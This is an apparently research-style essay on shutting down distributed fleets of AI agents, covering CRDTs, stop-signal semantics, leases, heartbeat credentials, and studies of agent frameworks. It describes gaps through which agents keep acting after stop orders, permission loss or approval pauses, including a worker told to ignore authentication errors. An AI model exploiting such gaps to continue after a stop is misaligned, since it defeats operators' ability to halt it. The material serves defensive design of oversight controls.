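A replica can make a negative answer final only after confirming that it has every relevant update, which normally requires hearing from all the other replicas. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a partial way around this for online shopping. If a checkout message arrives before the last changes to a shopping cart, the shop loses those changes. In an improved design, the customer's browser attaches a list of all the earlier changes to the checkout message, and each replica holds the checkout until it has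 processed every item on the list. The replica then needs to check only that the listed changes have arrived. This works because one browser made all the changes and can list them. In a fleet of 100 agents acting independently, no single machine has such a list.

### Data that merges without agreement

*ConflictSync* (2025) describes a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, as a data structure that lets any replica accept updates even without a network and brings all replicas to the same state once messages get through. Each type has a merge function that combines two copies. The result must not depend on the order or grouping of the merges, and merging the same copy twice must change nothing. Updates may only move the data forward, never back to an earlier state.

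The simplest CRDT is a set that only grows. Its one update adds an element, and its merge takes the union. If site A holds {x, y} and site B holds {y, z}, both end with {x, y, z}, even if the network repeats or reorders the messages. (An append-only log can merge in the same way, provided that each entry has its own identifier.)

Counters need more care to merge, because if replicas A and B both hold the number 3, those totals don't show whether they counted the same three events or six different ones. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) gives the usual solution. Each replica keeps a copy of a table with one entry per replica, and increases only its own entry. A merge keeps the larger number for each entry. If one copy has A: 3, B: 2 and another has A: 3, B: 4, the merged table has A: 3, B: 4, for a total of 7.

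Replicas that eventually agree may still give wrong answers before they do. *Keep CALM and CRDT On* (Laddad, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a shopping cart made of two growing sets, one for items added and one for items removed. The cart's contents are the added items minus the removed ones. A shopper adds a potato and a Ferrari, removes the Ferrari and checks out. If the checkout reaches a replica before the removal does, the shopper buys the Ferrari. Both sets merge correctly, but the subtraction is not monotone, because a new removal shrinks the result.

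Laddad and colleagues propose applying the CALM test to each query that a program runs on a CRDT. One safe query is whether a set of transactions contains more than 50 gift card purchases above $100. A replica returns "true" if it has records of at least 51, and "unknown" otherwise. It never returns "false", because other replicas may have recorded purchases that it hasn't received. The same rule is sensible for a monitor in a fleet, which can raise an alarm based on local evidence but should never give the all-clear on that basis.

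### A balance that must not fall below zero

Some operations must preserve a rule, such as that an account balance never falls below zero. Suppose two sites share an account with a balance of 100. During a partition, site A withdraws 80 and site B withdraws 70. Each site checks its own copy and finds the rule intact, with 20 left at A and 30 at B. After the merge, the balance is −50, whereas two deposits could not have taken it below zero.

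Deposits have a property that withdrawals lack, which *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) calls invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that every state of the data must satisfy. Operations are invariant confluent if two replicas can start from the same valid state, carry out operations separately while each keeps its own copy valid, and always get a valid state when they merge the copies. The paper proves that replicas can keep the rule, stay available, avoid coordination and reach a common state exactly when the operations are invariant confluent. Under the paper's definition of availability, a replica may refuse an operation only if the operation cancels itself or would break the rule on the data that the replica can see. A replica that rejected all withdrawals during a partition would therefore not count as available.

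The result depends on the rule and the operation together:

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance not below zero | Deposit | Yes |
| Balance not below zero | Withdrawal | No |
| No two users share an ID | User asks for a particular ID | No |
| No two users share an ID | Each replica assigns IDs from its own range | Yes |
| At least one user remains | Remove a user | No |
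| No record contains a forbidden value | Any | Yes |

The two rows on assigning IDs show that a small change in the request can remove the need for agreement. Replicas must agree before granting a request for number 7, because two of them could otherwise assign it to different agents. They can grant a request for any unused number without agreement if each replica has been given its own share of the numbers in advance. Spending limits pose the same problem as account balances, except that the total rises towards a ceiling instead of falling towards a floor.

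*Complete CALM* treats invariant confluence as a case of lifted monotonicity. A's withdrawal and B's withdrawal each lead to a permitted state, but no permitted state includes both.

Bailis and colleagues also analyzed TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 of its 12 rules needed no coordination. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. Their prototype gives each order a temporary identifier and assigns the real number at the last moment, on the one server that holds the counter. The prototype processed 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best. They calculate that if servers in Virginia and Oregon had to agree on each conflicting operation, they could complete about 12 a second, because each agreement takes 83 milliseconds.

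(The benchmark is not an agent fleet, and its proportion of 10 in 12 need not carry over.)

A process may also need agreement at only one step. In Hellerstein's example, a store's replicas all take their commands from one shared log. The machines that maintain the log must agree on the order of commands. The replicas can then execute them without consulting one another, so extra locks in the store would only slow it down. The machines do not need to agree on the order of two commands if that order never affects anything a user can see.

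Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only rules that someone has written down. If the operator of the shared account forgot to state that the balance must not fall below zero, the analysis would classify withdrawals as safe.

### Where the test can mislead

The whole approach has a similar weakness, because it tests a designer's description of the operation. In the election, the result depended on whether "no winner" was provisional. If a designer declared every output provisional, or treated all outputs as equivalent, any operation would pass. *Complete CALM* allows such orders mathematically but relies on the designer to choose ones that are faithful to the application. A description that lists only complete inputs also passes trivially, since it leaves out the moments when a replica has to answer with partial information.

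When an agent acts on an answer, the test for whether replicas must agree has to cover the action as well as the answer. B's gateway can report "no stop received so far", which is true and remains true. But if it then lets a payment through, that payment is not provisional, however the earlier answer was worded. The test should therefore treat checking for a stop order and paying as a single operation.

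Whether an operation needs coordination also depends on what the network guarantees. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that some non-monotone operations need no coordination when machines work in synchronized rounds and broadcast their messages, so half of the CALM theorem fails in that setting. If a machine has received nothing by the end of a round, it can conclude that no message was sent. It can't conclude this during a partition, because a message may have been sent and lost.

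An operation that passes the test can still give a late answer. Complete CALM guarantees that a common state exists, but not that the replicas ever reach it, which requires working links and a suitable program. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that confluence does not guarantee that a read returns the latest write. Suppose the gift card monitor runs at both sites, and each site records 30 suspicious purchases during a ten-minute partition. The fleet has seen 60, which is over the limit of 50, but both replicas answer "unknown" until the link returns. Neither answer is wrong, but no alarm sounds during the partition. If the designer required an up-to-date count instead, the 2002 theorem would apply again.

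## Shutdown signals

"Stopped" on a console can mean that someone issued the shutdown order, that every site received it, that the agents' processes ended, or that nothing the agents began can still have an effect. An operator who has just found agents paying false invoices cares about the last meaning, but a console can easily show "stopped" based on one of the others.

Each claim needs its own evidence. In the two-site example the link failed at 12:00, the order came at 12:01 and the link returned at 12:10, so the operator can make each claim at a different time:

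| Claim | Evidence for it | When the operator has it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone issued the order | The console's own record | 12:01 |
| Every site received it | An acknowledgement from each site | Just after 12:10 |
| The agents' processes ended | A report from the machines that ran them | Once B's harnesses have exited |
| No further effect can occur | Word from every tool and service that it has finished, cancelled or will refuse whatever the agents sent | When the last open request is settled |

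A claim lower in the table does not follow from the one above it. A process can end and leave a payment request waiting in another company's queue. It can also end without receiving an order, because its machine lost power. If B's gateway refuses every call, the agents behind it have no further effect even though their processes keep running.

If B receives the order and halts but its acknowledgement is lost on the way to A, the console looks the same as if the order had never arrived. The operator can still resend the order safely, because stopping a site that has already stopped changes nothing.

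*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines an action's effect as occurring at the commit point, after which the tool cannot take the action back by itself. An email takes effect when the tool hands it over for delivery, and a payment takes effect when the request that captures the money goes out. Preparing the email or asking a gateway for permission does not count as an effect. Under this definition, the last claim in the table means that no request from the agents will pass its commit point from now on.

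### Why a consistent stop order is not enough

Linearizability restricts the values that reads and writes of the stop order return. It does not restrict the payments that agents make after reading the order, so agents can keep acting even when the stop order is linearizable.

This can happen when the write never finishes. Suppose the fleet uses the centralized design of Gilbert and Lynch, with the machine that holds the value at site B. At 12:01 the operator at A writes "stop", the message gets lost, and the console shows "pending". A's gateway cannot read the order either, so A's 60 agents stand idle. B's gateway reads "run" from the machine next to it, so B's 40 agents, which the operator cannot reach, keep working until 12:10. Every value that any machine returns is correct because the write has not finished, so the system is consistent throughout.

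A payment can also go through after a confirmed stop without a partition. Suppose B's gateway reads "run" a tenth of a second before 12:01 and forwards a payment. The operator then writes "stop", and the console confirms it within a fraction of a second. At 12:01:02 the payment service captures the money, even though the read was correct when it happened and the write finished properly.

A gateway can close this gap by keeping a list of the requests it has admitted whose outcomes are not yet confirmed. When a stop arrives, it refuses new requests, tries to cancel the open ones through the services handling them, and acknowledges the stop only when the list is empty. A request that timed out stays on the list until the service reports its outcome. The acknowledgement then supports the claim that no further effect can occur, at least for everything that passes through the gateway. It also takes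 longer to arrive, and a slow outside service can delay it indefinitely.

Linearizability is not necessary for a successful stop either. A gateway that stops its agents whenever it loses contact violates linearizability, but its agents never act after a missed stop order.

### Run until told to stop, or run only while permitted

Stop designs differ mainly in what an agent does when it receives no messages. An agent designed to "run until told to stop" continues, while one designed to "run only while permitted" halts when its current permission expires.

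Site B's agents make 21,600 late calls (40 agents × 540 seconds) because they run until told to stop. In general, n agents that each make r calls a second make n × r × d calls after the order is given, where d is the time in seconds the order takes to arrive. Nobody knows d in advance. The cut in Azure's West US region in July 2026 lasted up to 3 hours and 42 minutes. If someone gave the order at the start of a cut that long, the same 40 agents would make 532,800 late calls.

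Suppose n agents each make at most r calls per second and run only while they hold a lease, which is a permission that expires L seconds after the last contact. They can then make at most n × r × L calls after a shutdown order, provided their clocks enforce the expiry correctly. The operator chooses L, so this limit holds however long the partition lasts. It also holds if the console is destroyed or the operator falls ill, because the agents stop without anyone sending a message.

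B's agents go idle in every partition longer than L, including the great majority in which nobody wanted them to stop. An attacker can also now halt the site by cutting the link. CAP still applies, because B's agents stop as a result of the site giving up availability.

According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials that a halted agent needs. The company says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may well be true at every checkpoint that has received the order, but an agent behind a checkpoint that hasn't received it can continue.

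In 2024, the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed the opposite default, in which AI chips would have an "operating license" and would not run without valid authorization. A cut-off chip would eventually stop without receiving an order. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that the think tank considers them too easy to circumvent for this purpose.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

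OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the "only while permitted" kind that the company has built for its own research. The system tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks the job's permission and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated. The job can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order, because the engines cache recent permissions for a while instead of checking for updates on every request. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay and wants stops to be immediate.

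If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines fail closed, refusing all requests that depend on it until it is back. An engine that lost its connection to Control Room would presumably do the same once its cached permissions ran out, since the two failures look much alike from the engine's side. If B's 40 agents worked under this rule and lost contact at the moment of the order, they could make at most 40 × 35 = 1,400 further calls.

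The 35-second figure covers only research jobs (training, evaluation and data processing). OpenAI repeated it on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, also ties it to research jobs. According to 凤凰网, the models that OpenAI serves to customers run on a different, more centralized architecture with its own emergency procedures. The figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly a customer's fleet of agents would stop.

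The measured shutdown time also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. The monitoring models can pause a job themselves if the risk is high enough, but staff may take much longer to respond to an alert. Axios, describing OpenAI's earlier overhaul of its response system, reported that responders had to pause the activity unless they identified a false alarm within 30 minutes, which is far longer than the cache delay.

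Finally, a shutdown signal stops the model's output. Without that output, the harness gets no new tool calls, so the agent's loop effectively ends. But a script the agent has already launched doesn't need the model and could run for hours. OpenAI limits the damage by training its models in environments without internet access, where a leftover script can reach little. An agent that works on live customer systems lacks this protection, so the operator would also have to stop the script or block its requests.

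### Stops that fail on a working network

Khan measured how far the stop functions in common agent software fall short when every message arrives. The study tested six open-source frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build harnesses: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All offer some way to pause a run for human approval or review, cancel it, or set a time limit.

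Khan first listed what an operator would expect of such functions. Nothing that needs approval should happen during the pause, a rejected action should never happen, each action should happen at most once when a run resumes, and nothing more should happen after the operator has seen a cancellation or timeout. The tests were small programs without a language model. Each recorded exactly when its action took effect, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

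| Expectation | Frameworks tested | Frameworks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect during an approval pause | 5 | 5 |
| Rejection prevents the action | 5 | 5 |
| Resuming does not repeat an action | 5 | 2 |
| No effect after cancellation | 6 | 6, in at least one configuration |
| No effect after a timeout | 6 | 3, and a fourth reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect |

(CrewAI is missing from the first two rows because it only lets a person review an action afterwards.)

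The two failures in the first rows are the same failure, because an action that took effect during the pause had already happened when the person rejected it. A faster response would not have helped. When Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, the action took effect during the pause in all 20 runs at each setting.

Khan then had four real models attempt each of three tasks 100 times in LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the run was supposed to be waiting for approval. This happened in 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's chat model. The framework let the action through every time a model's plan exposed the gap, so the differences come entirely from how the models planned their work.

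Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to provoke the failure, so the resulting 18% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that other researchers wrote, the models mostly performed consequential actions one at a time, and the pattern behind the 215 failures did not appear in any of the 71 cases where it could have. A more serious variant did appear for GPT-4o. Newer models may plan differently, which could make the failure more or less common, so the way a model plans is a poor basis for a safety function.

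Khan acknowledges that the expectations about how the frameworks should behave come from their functions' names and documentation, not from a formal specification, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs. That distinction matters for blame, but an operator who clicked "reject" on a refund that had already gone out has the same problem either way. Khan found 13 public reports of users running into some of these failures in three projects' issue trackers, including repeated work after a resume and a cancelled job that ran to completion. In none of them did a user describe an action taking effect during an approval pause.

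Because the gaps arise in the frameworks' own control flow, Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects the outside world. It holds an action until the person decides, refuses it permanently after a rejection, lets a repeated action through only once, and refuses anything a cancelled run submits later. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, no action got through during a pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each write and refused no legitimate writes in the τ-bench episodes.

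This result holds only if every route to the outside world passes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation. Khan can have the operating system block all other network routes, but the operator needs further restrictions for files or memory that a malicious tool shares with other programs.

Switching to sturdier software is not enough. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a restarted job does not repeat it. It prevented the repeated actions, as its design intends, but not the other failures. (Temporal's documentation does not suggest that it would hold back other work during an approval pause.)

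No link failed in any of these tests, so a perfect network would not have prevented any failure in the table. The CAP theorem therefore explains only some failed stops. Khan measured SoundGate's capacity on a single machine. In a fleet with several sites, the theorem would apply to SoundGate as it does to any other gateway, and SoundGate would have to give up either consistency or availability during a partition.

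### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (wording as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk systems include those used for the purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.

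The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a July 2026 amendment, changed the Act's timetable. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for other high-risk systems start in August 2028. The amendment did not change the human-oversight duties themselves.

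The stop-button clause sets no time limit and does not mention networks. Of the four claims, the claim that the agents' processes have ended best fits "come to a halt", but "in a safe state" seems to require more, since a system is hardly in a safe state while its last payment is still in transit. A button that halts site A but leaves B running until the link returns would be difficult to defend under this wording, because the system as a whole has not halted. A fleet that runs only while permitted would come closer to meeting the clause, as long as someone has worked out what a safe state is for an agent that stops without warning.

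### When halting does damage

An agent moving a customer's records may delete the old copy before it finishes writing the new one. If it is shut down at that point, the records are lost. Khan's gate does not solve this because it evaluates each action separately, and Khan explicitly excludes any guarantee that a multi-stage operation will either finish or undo itself.

To avoid leaving an operation half done, operators usually let the agent complete or reverse it before stopping. Those closing steps are effects that occur after the stop signal, so the operator can claim only that "no further effect can occur except these steps". The operator must also define the steps beforehand, because an agent that is cut off cannot ask which ones are acceptable. A short list is sensible for operations that do harm when half done. If the list is long, or if the agent decides what belongs on it, the stop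 does little to limit what the agent can do.

Stopping one part of a system while the rest continues can also cause trouble later. In an incident report, OpenAI describes a disruption of about 30 minutes to several of its models, which it traces to a protective circuit breaker that had paused some scheduling of computing capacity. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service together.

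The harm came from the release, and the report mentions no damage from the pause itself. The same thing could easily happen in an agent fleet. If harnesses queue their calls during a stop, lifting the stop sends out a burst of payments and deletions that agents planned in different circumstances. It is safer to discard the queue or make each agent plan again from current information.

The objection that halting does harm is a good reason to plan how agents halt and restart, but a much weaker reason to let disconnected agents continue by default. An agent the operator wanted to stop can also do harm by continuing.

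### Any site can stop the fleet, but resuming takes all of them

Resuming is also harder than stopping for a reason that has nothing to do with queues. Suppose both sites may issue a stop for the whole fleet, and the merge rule is that "stop" always wins, which makes the stop order a very simple conflict-free replicated data type. Either site can issue a stop during a partition without consulting the other, because nothing the other site may have done can invalidate it. (Its own agents halt at once. The other site's agents still have to receive the order.)

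Now let people lift stops as well. Give each order its own number. Every site keeps a set S of the orders it knows of and a set L of those it knows someone has lifted. Both sets only grow, and sites merge them by taking unions. Agents may run only if

S ⊆ L,

that is, if someone has lifted every order. Adding an order to S is safe anywhere. But "someone has lifted every order" implies that no other order exists, which a cut-off site cannot know.

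In the example, A issues order 1 at 12:01. At 12:03 an engineer at B finds a leaked file and issues order 2, also for the whole fleet. At 12:05 the operator at A decides order 1 was a false alarm and lifts it. A now has S = {1} and L = {1}, so its 60 agents restart. By 12:10 they have made 60 × 300 = 18,000 calls while order 2 is in force. When the link returns, both sites have S = {1, 2} and L = {1}, and A's agents halt again.

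A simpler design that stored one value and let the most recent write win would lose order 2, although nobody had lifted it. When the link returned, A's "run" from 12:05 would replace B's "stop" from 12:03, and B's agents would start working too.

A stop can also be out of date, if someone has lifted it but the site has not yet received the update. The site then stays idle longer than necessary, but it violates no one's order. It therefore makes sense to let "stop" spread freely and to make "resume" wait for every site that may have issued a stop.

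Giving one console sole power over fleet-wide stops would avoid the wait, because that console would have a record of every stop order and its operator could lift any of them without consulting anyone. But the engineer at B who found the leaked file could not then stop the fleet during the partition. A reasonable compromise is to let A's console stop every agent and B's staff stop only B's agents. A can then restart its own agents without consulting B, while B's agents can restart only after both A's and B's orders are lifted. The engineer can still halt the 40 agents at B immediately, but has to telephone A about the other 60.

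## Permissions that expire without a message

A cut-off site can't receive notice that a lease has expired, so a clock at the site has to end the permission. How reliably the lease limits late calls depends on that clock and the program that reads it.

### A time limit that starts when the link returns

Delayed-t consistency, the weaker guarantee that Gilbert and Lynch defined for machines with clocks, sets such a limit. Once the network has gone longer than t without losing a message, every later read must reflect every write that finished before that period began.

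Their algorithm adds numbering and retries to the centralized design with a timeout. The central machine numbers each new value. If a read times out, the machine handling it returns the highest-numbered value it has received. A machine that receives a write request passes the value to the central machine. If it gets no answer, it still confirms the write to the client and keeps resending the value. The central machine also resends each new value until every machine has acknowledged it. The retries are frequent enough to finish within t once messages get through.

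Suppose the central machine is at site A and t is five seconds. The operator writes "stop" at 12:01. B's gateway times out on every read and returns "run" until the link comes back at 12:10:00, and it must return "stop" from about 12:10:05. B's agents make the same 21,600 late calls as before, plus up to 200 in the last five seconds. If the link stayed down for a month, Delayed-t consistency would let B's agents keep working throughout. The operator instead needs a time limit that starts at B's last contact with A.

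### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, described such a time limit, called a lease, for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. The server might let a workstation use its copy for ten seconds without asking again. If someone wants to change the file during that time, the server must first get approval from every workstation that holds a lease on it. If the server cannot reach one of them, it waits until that workstation's lease expires. After the lease expires, the workstation must contact the server before it uses its copy again.

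In the fleet, B's gateway could hold a 30-second lease on the value "run". When the operator orders a stop, the console shows "pending" until B approves or the lease expires. It can then show "stopped" without having heard from B. No read returns a wrong value, because the write has not finished while the lease is running, and afterwards B's gateway has no value to return. The writer waits for at most one lease term, and then the reader goes without an answer. (The confirmation covers only new calls. A payment that B admitted earlier may still be open.)

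Short leases need frequent renewals, but the extra load can be small. Gray and Cheriton estimated it using file traffic from an experimental operating system at Stanford. A ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what a check on every read would require. The server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Agents at B make 40 calls a second between them, so one renewal every ten seconds would replace about 400 separate checks.

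For files that many workstations share and few people change, Gray and Cheriton suggest a method with even less overhead. The server regularly broadcasts a single extension that renews the leases on all these files. Before a file changes, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for its lease to expire. The server doesn't have to contact the leaseholders or know who they are.

### The margin for clock error

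The leaseholder has to stop before the server assumes that it has stopped. If the server grants a term of t_s, the holder can safely use only

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε),

where m_prop is the time the message spends on the network, m_proc is the time each end needs to process it, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. With a 30-second lease, 200 milliseconds on the network, 50 milliseconds of processing at each end and an allowance of 100 milliseconds, the holder has 29.6 seconds.

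Only two kinds of clock error are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may accept the change too early, and if the holder's clock runs slow, the holder may keep using the lease after it has expired. The opposite errors only end leases sooner than necessary.

The clocks do not have to show the same time of day, as long as they run at nearly the same rate. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives the exact condition for a protocol in which a majority of several machines grants the lease. Let every clock's rate be within a factor of 1 ± ρ of real time. The holder counts D_P seconds on its clock, starting no later than the grant, and the granting machines count D_A seconds on theirs. The lease is safe if

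D_P(1 + ρ) ≤ D_A(1 − ρ).

A 30-second lease needs a margin of only about 0.6 seconds even if clocks are wrong by 1%, so steady drift is a minor problem. Crashes are harder to handle. The protocol dates from 2012 and two databases implemented it, but nobody had formally checked it until Trencséni did. He found that two owners could hold the lease at once if one of the granting machines restarted around the time of a renewal. A restarted machine has lost its record of what it granted, so it must refuse all requests for a while. For the same reason, a console that loses its record of leases must wait for the longest one to expire before it shows "stopped".

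### A pause between the check and the action

A program with a correct clock can still act on an expired lease if it is paused when the lease expires. Kleppmann (2016) describes how this happens in a critique of Redlock, an algorithm for granting leases. A program obtains a lease, checks that it is still valid, and then pauses, for example while the language runtime cleans up memory. Such pauses are usually short but have sometimes lasted several minutes. When the program resumes, it makes the write it had planned, even though the lease has expired. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

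Checking again just before the write does not solve the problem, because the pause can come after that check. The network can also delay the request. According to Kleppmann, packets were delayed for about 90 seconds in one incident at GitHub. In the fleet, an agent's harness at B could check a 30-second lease at 12:00:29 and send a payment that arrives at 12:01:59, almost a minute after the stop order.

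An administrator or a synchronization program can suddenly move a time-of-day clock forwards or backwards, and Redis, the data store Redlock runs on, measured expiry by such a clock. A timer that only counts elapsed seconds avoids this problem. *LeaseGuard* (2025) notes that clocks with a known limit on their error are becoming more common, and some newer lease protocols use them, but no clock prevents a pause.

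Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lease passes to another program. Suppose a program with token 33 pauses and loses its lease, and another program receives token 34 and writes to storage. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage service rejects the request because it has already received token 34. This works when another program takes over the lease, but after a stop order none does, so a payment service at B that has never received a token above 33 would still accept the late request.

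The service that carries out the action therefore has to check the expiry time itself, as late as possible. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) states the rule that a check protects a write only if the two form one atomic step, so that nothing can happen between them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds this rule into services for AI agents. In the same step as the action, the service either validates the agent's permission or uses up a short-lived, single-use grant. The services in the study refused to act when an agent had lost its permission after passing an earlier check.

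Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice a lost permission by themselves. The prompt stated the authorization rule, and five models then worked on tasks during which their permission changed. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorized effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer for the other two. Without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A model's own caution is therefore a poor replacement for a permission check in the service, especially during a partition, when no notice can arrive.

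Even so, a small gap remains, because a permission can expire while the database has its record locked for a change. If the service pauses for too long between reading its clock and completing a payment, the payment goes through late. The documentation for Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, recommends setting the lease timeout above the longest expected pause. This makes late actions unlikely but can't rule them out, since a pause may last longer than expected.

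### Heartbeats that any gateway can check

A gateway that asks a central server whether an agent's lease is still valid has the same problem as before when the link fails. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a credential that a gateway can check on its own. It is meant to stop "zombie agents", the paper's term for sub-agents that keep using valid credentials after the operator has shut down their parent. In the paper's example, an orchestrator starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's code, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator kills the orchestrator when it begins to introduce security flaws, but the sub-agents can keep submitting code until their tokens expire.

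In this scheme, the parent regularly sends heartbeats, which are signed messages showing that it is still running and still authorizes its children. It has one key pair for its own requests and another only for heartbeats. It derives each child's private key from its own key material. The child's credential contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the parent's public heartbeat key together with the child's identifier, so a heartbeat from another parent will not match.

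Time is divided into numbered epochs of Δh seconds. In each epoch the parent signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the epoch number, and sends the result to its children by whatever route is available. When a child wants to use a tool, the gateway gives it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat and returns everything to the gateway, which checks four things:

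1. The heartbeat is recent enough. Its epoch may be at most W_max/Δh epochs behind the current one on the gateway's own clock.
2. The signature on the heartbeat comes from the parent's heartbeat key.
3. The fingerprint in the credential matches this parent and this child.
4. The child's own key signed the reply.

The gateway needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it must have stored before the link failed. Once the parent stops, its last heartbeat ages until the first check fails, so the gateway doesn't need to receive a message.

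Deochake calls the longest time for which a child can still authenticate after the parent stops W_z, and proves that

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε,

where ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. The recommended settings are 10 seconds for Δh and 30 seconds for W_max. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and stops immediately. The gateway accepts that heartbeat for the rest of its epoch and for the next three, until 12:00:40. If the parent stops at 12:00:09 instead, the heartbeat still expires at 12:00:40, only 31 seconds later. The extra Δh in the formula comes from counting in whole epochs. If the gateway's clock is 30 seconds behind, the limit rises to 70 seconds, while a clock that runs ahead cuts off legitimate agents early.

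Deochake compares the 40 seconds with the 3,600 seconds of a one-hour token and reports a 90-fold improvement. Much of that factor comes from the choice of an hour, since the improvement over the five-minute certificates in the same paper is 7.5-fold. More usefully, the scheme reduces the overhead of short lifetimes. One heartbeat serves all of a parent's children. For 1,000 children, the traffic is roughly 16 kilobytes a second, and no central server has to issue 1,000 fresh credentials every 40 seconds.

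### Tests with running agents

Deochake tested the scheme with agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and did software work in a sandbox, killing the orchestrator while five workers were making tool calls continuously. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls during the 44.7-second test. With heartbeats set for a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats ended the agents' access sooner without slowing their work. At that rate, the workers with one-hour tokens could have made about 14,000 calls in the full hour.

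In another test, a worker was told to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With only a guardrail inside its own program, it made 20 calls after its permission had ended. With heartbeats, it tried ten more calls, and the gateway refused them all. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, where the limit was again 20 seconds.

The measurements matched the formula closely but not exactly. In one stress test with a limit of 8 seconds, a grandchild agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, so an operator should allow a small margin. Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single workstation, partly with simulated network delays, and has not tested how heartbeats spread across real data centres in several regions.

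Randomly lost heartbeats do little harm. In a simulation where the network dropped 10% of them, the gateway wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, because it refuses an agent only after four missed heartbeats in a row. But a partition stops every heartbeat, so a legitimate group of agents freezes after 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work.

The proposed remedies can all delay expiry. A grace period of g epochs adds g × Δh to the limit. The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance, but these remain usable after it has stopped. Deochake lists a small supply of them among the measures that do not weaken safety, because the operator can replace the heartbeat key. That argument fails in a partition, because the gateway must receive the new key. Three epochs signed in advance could then add 30 seconds.

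If someone steals the parent's heartbeat key, the problem is worse, because the thief can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake therefore assumes that secure hardware protects the key. If that protection fails, the operator must again rely on revocation notices sent over the network.

### An operator who cannot reach the parent

The 40 seconds start when the parent stops, which may be long after the operator decides to stop it. If the orchestrator runs at site B, next to its sub-agents and their gateway, an operator at A cannot kill it while the link is down. It keeps sending heartbeats inside B, and the gateway keeps accepting them. B's 40 agents make all 21,600 late calls, and every check passes as designed, because the heartbeats show that the orchestrator is running but don't indicate whether the operator still wants it to run.

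The operator can fix this by making A's console the root of the hierarchy. B's gateway then has to check for a recent heartbeat from every level, including the console. When the link fails, the console's heartbeats no longer reach B, and all of B's agents lose their access within about 40 seconds, whether or not anyone has ordered a stop. If the source of the heartbeats were at B instead, B would keep working during the partition.

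### A limit on the number of calls

A lease limits how long an agent can continue, but a fast agent can do a great deal in a short time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares two limits on the calls an agent can make after a revocation:

| Type of credential | Maximum calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Expires after a time TTL | v × TTL |
| Expires after n calls | n |

Here v is the agent's speed in calls per unit of time, and TTL, or time to live, is the credential's lifetime. An agent with the second type starts with a budget of n calls and must ask the authority for more when it has used them all. The authority refuses if someone has revoked the credential. An agent that had used k calls when the credential was revoked has n − k left, so it can make at most n calls after the revocation. A faster agent uses up its budget sooner but cannot make more calls.

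Parakhin simulates a sales agent that makes 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The authority revokes the agent's credential at the start. The agent then makes 6,000 unauthorized calls if the credential expires after 60 ticks, but only 50 if it expires after 50 calls. Parakhin reports this 120-fold reduction as the paper's central empirical result.

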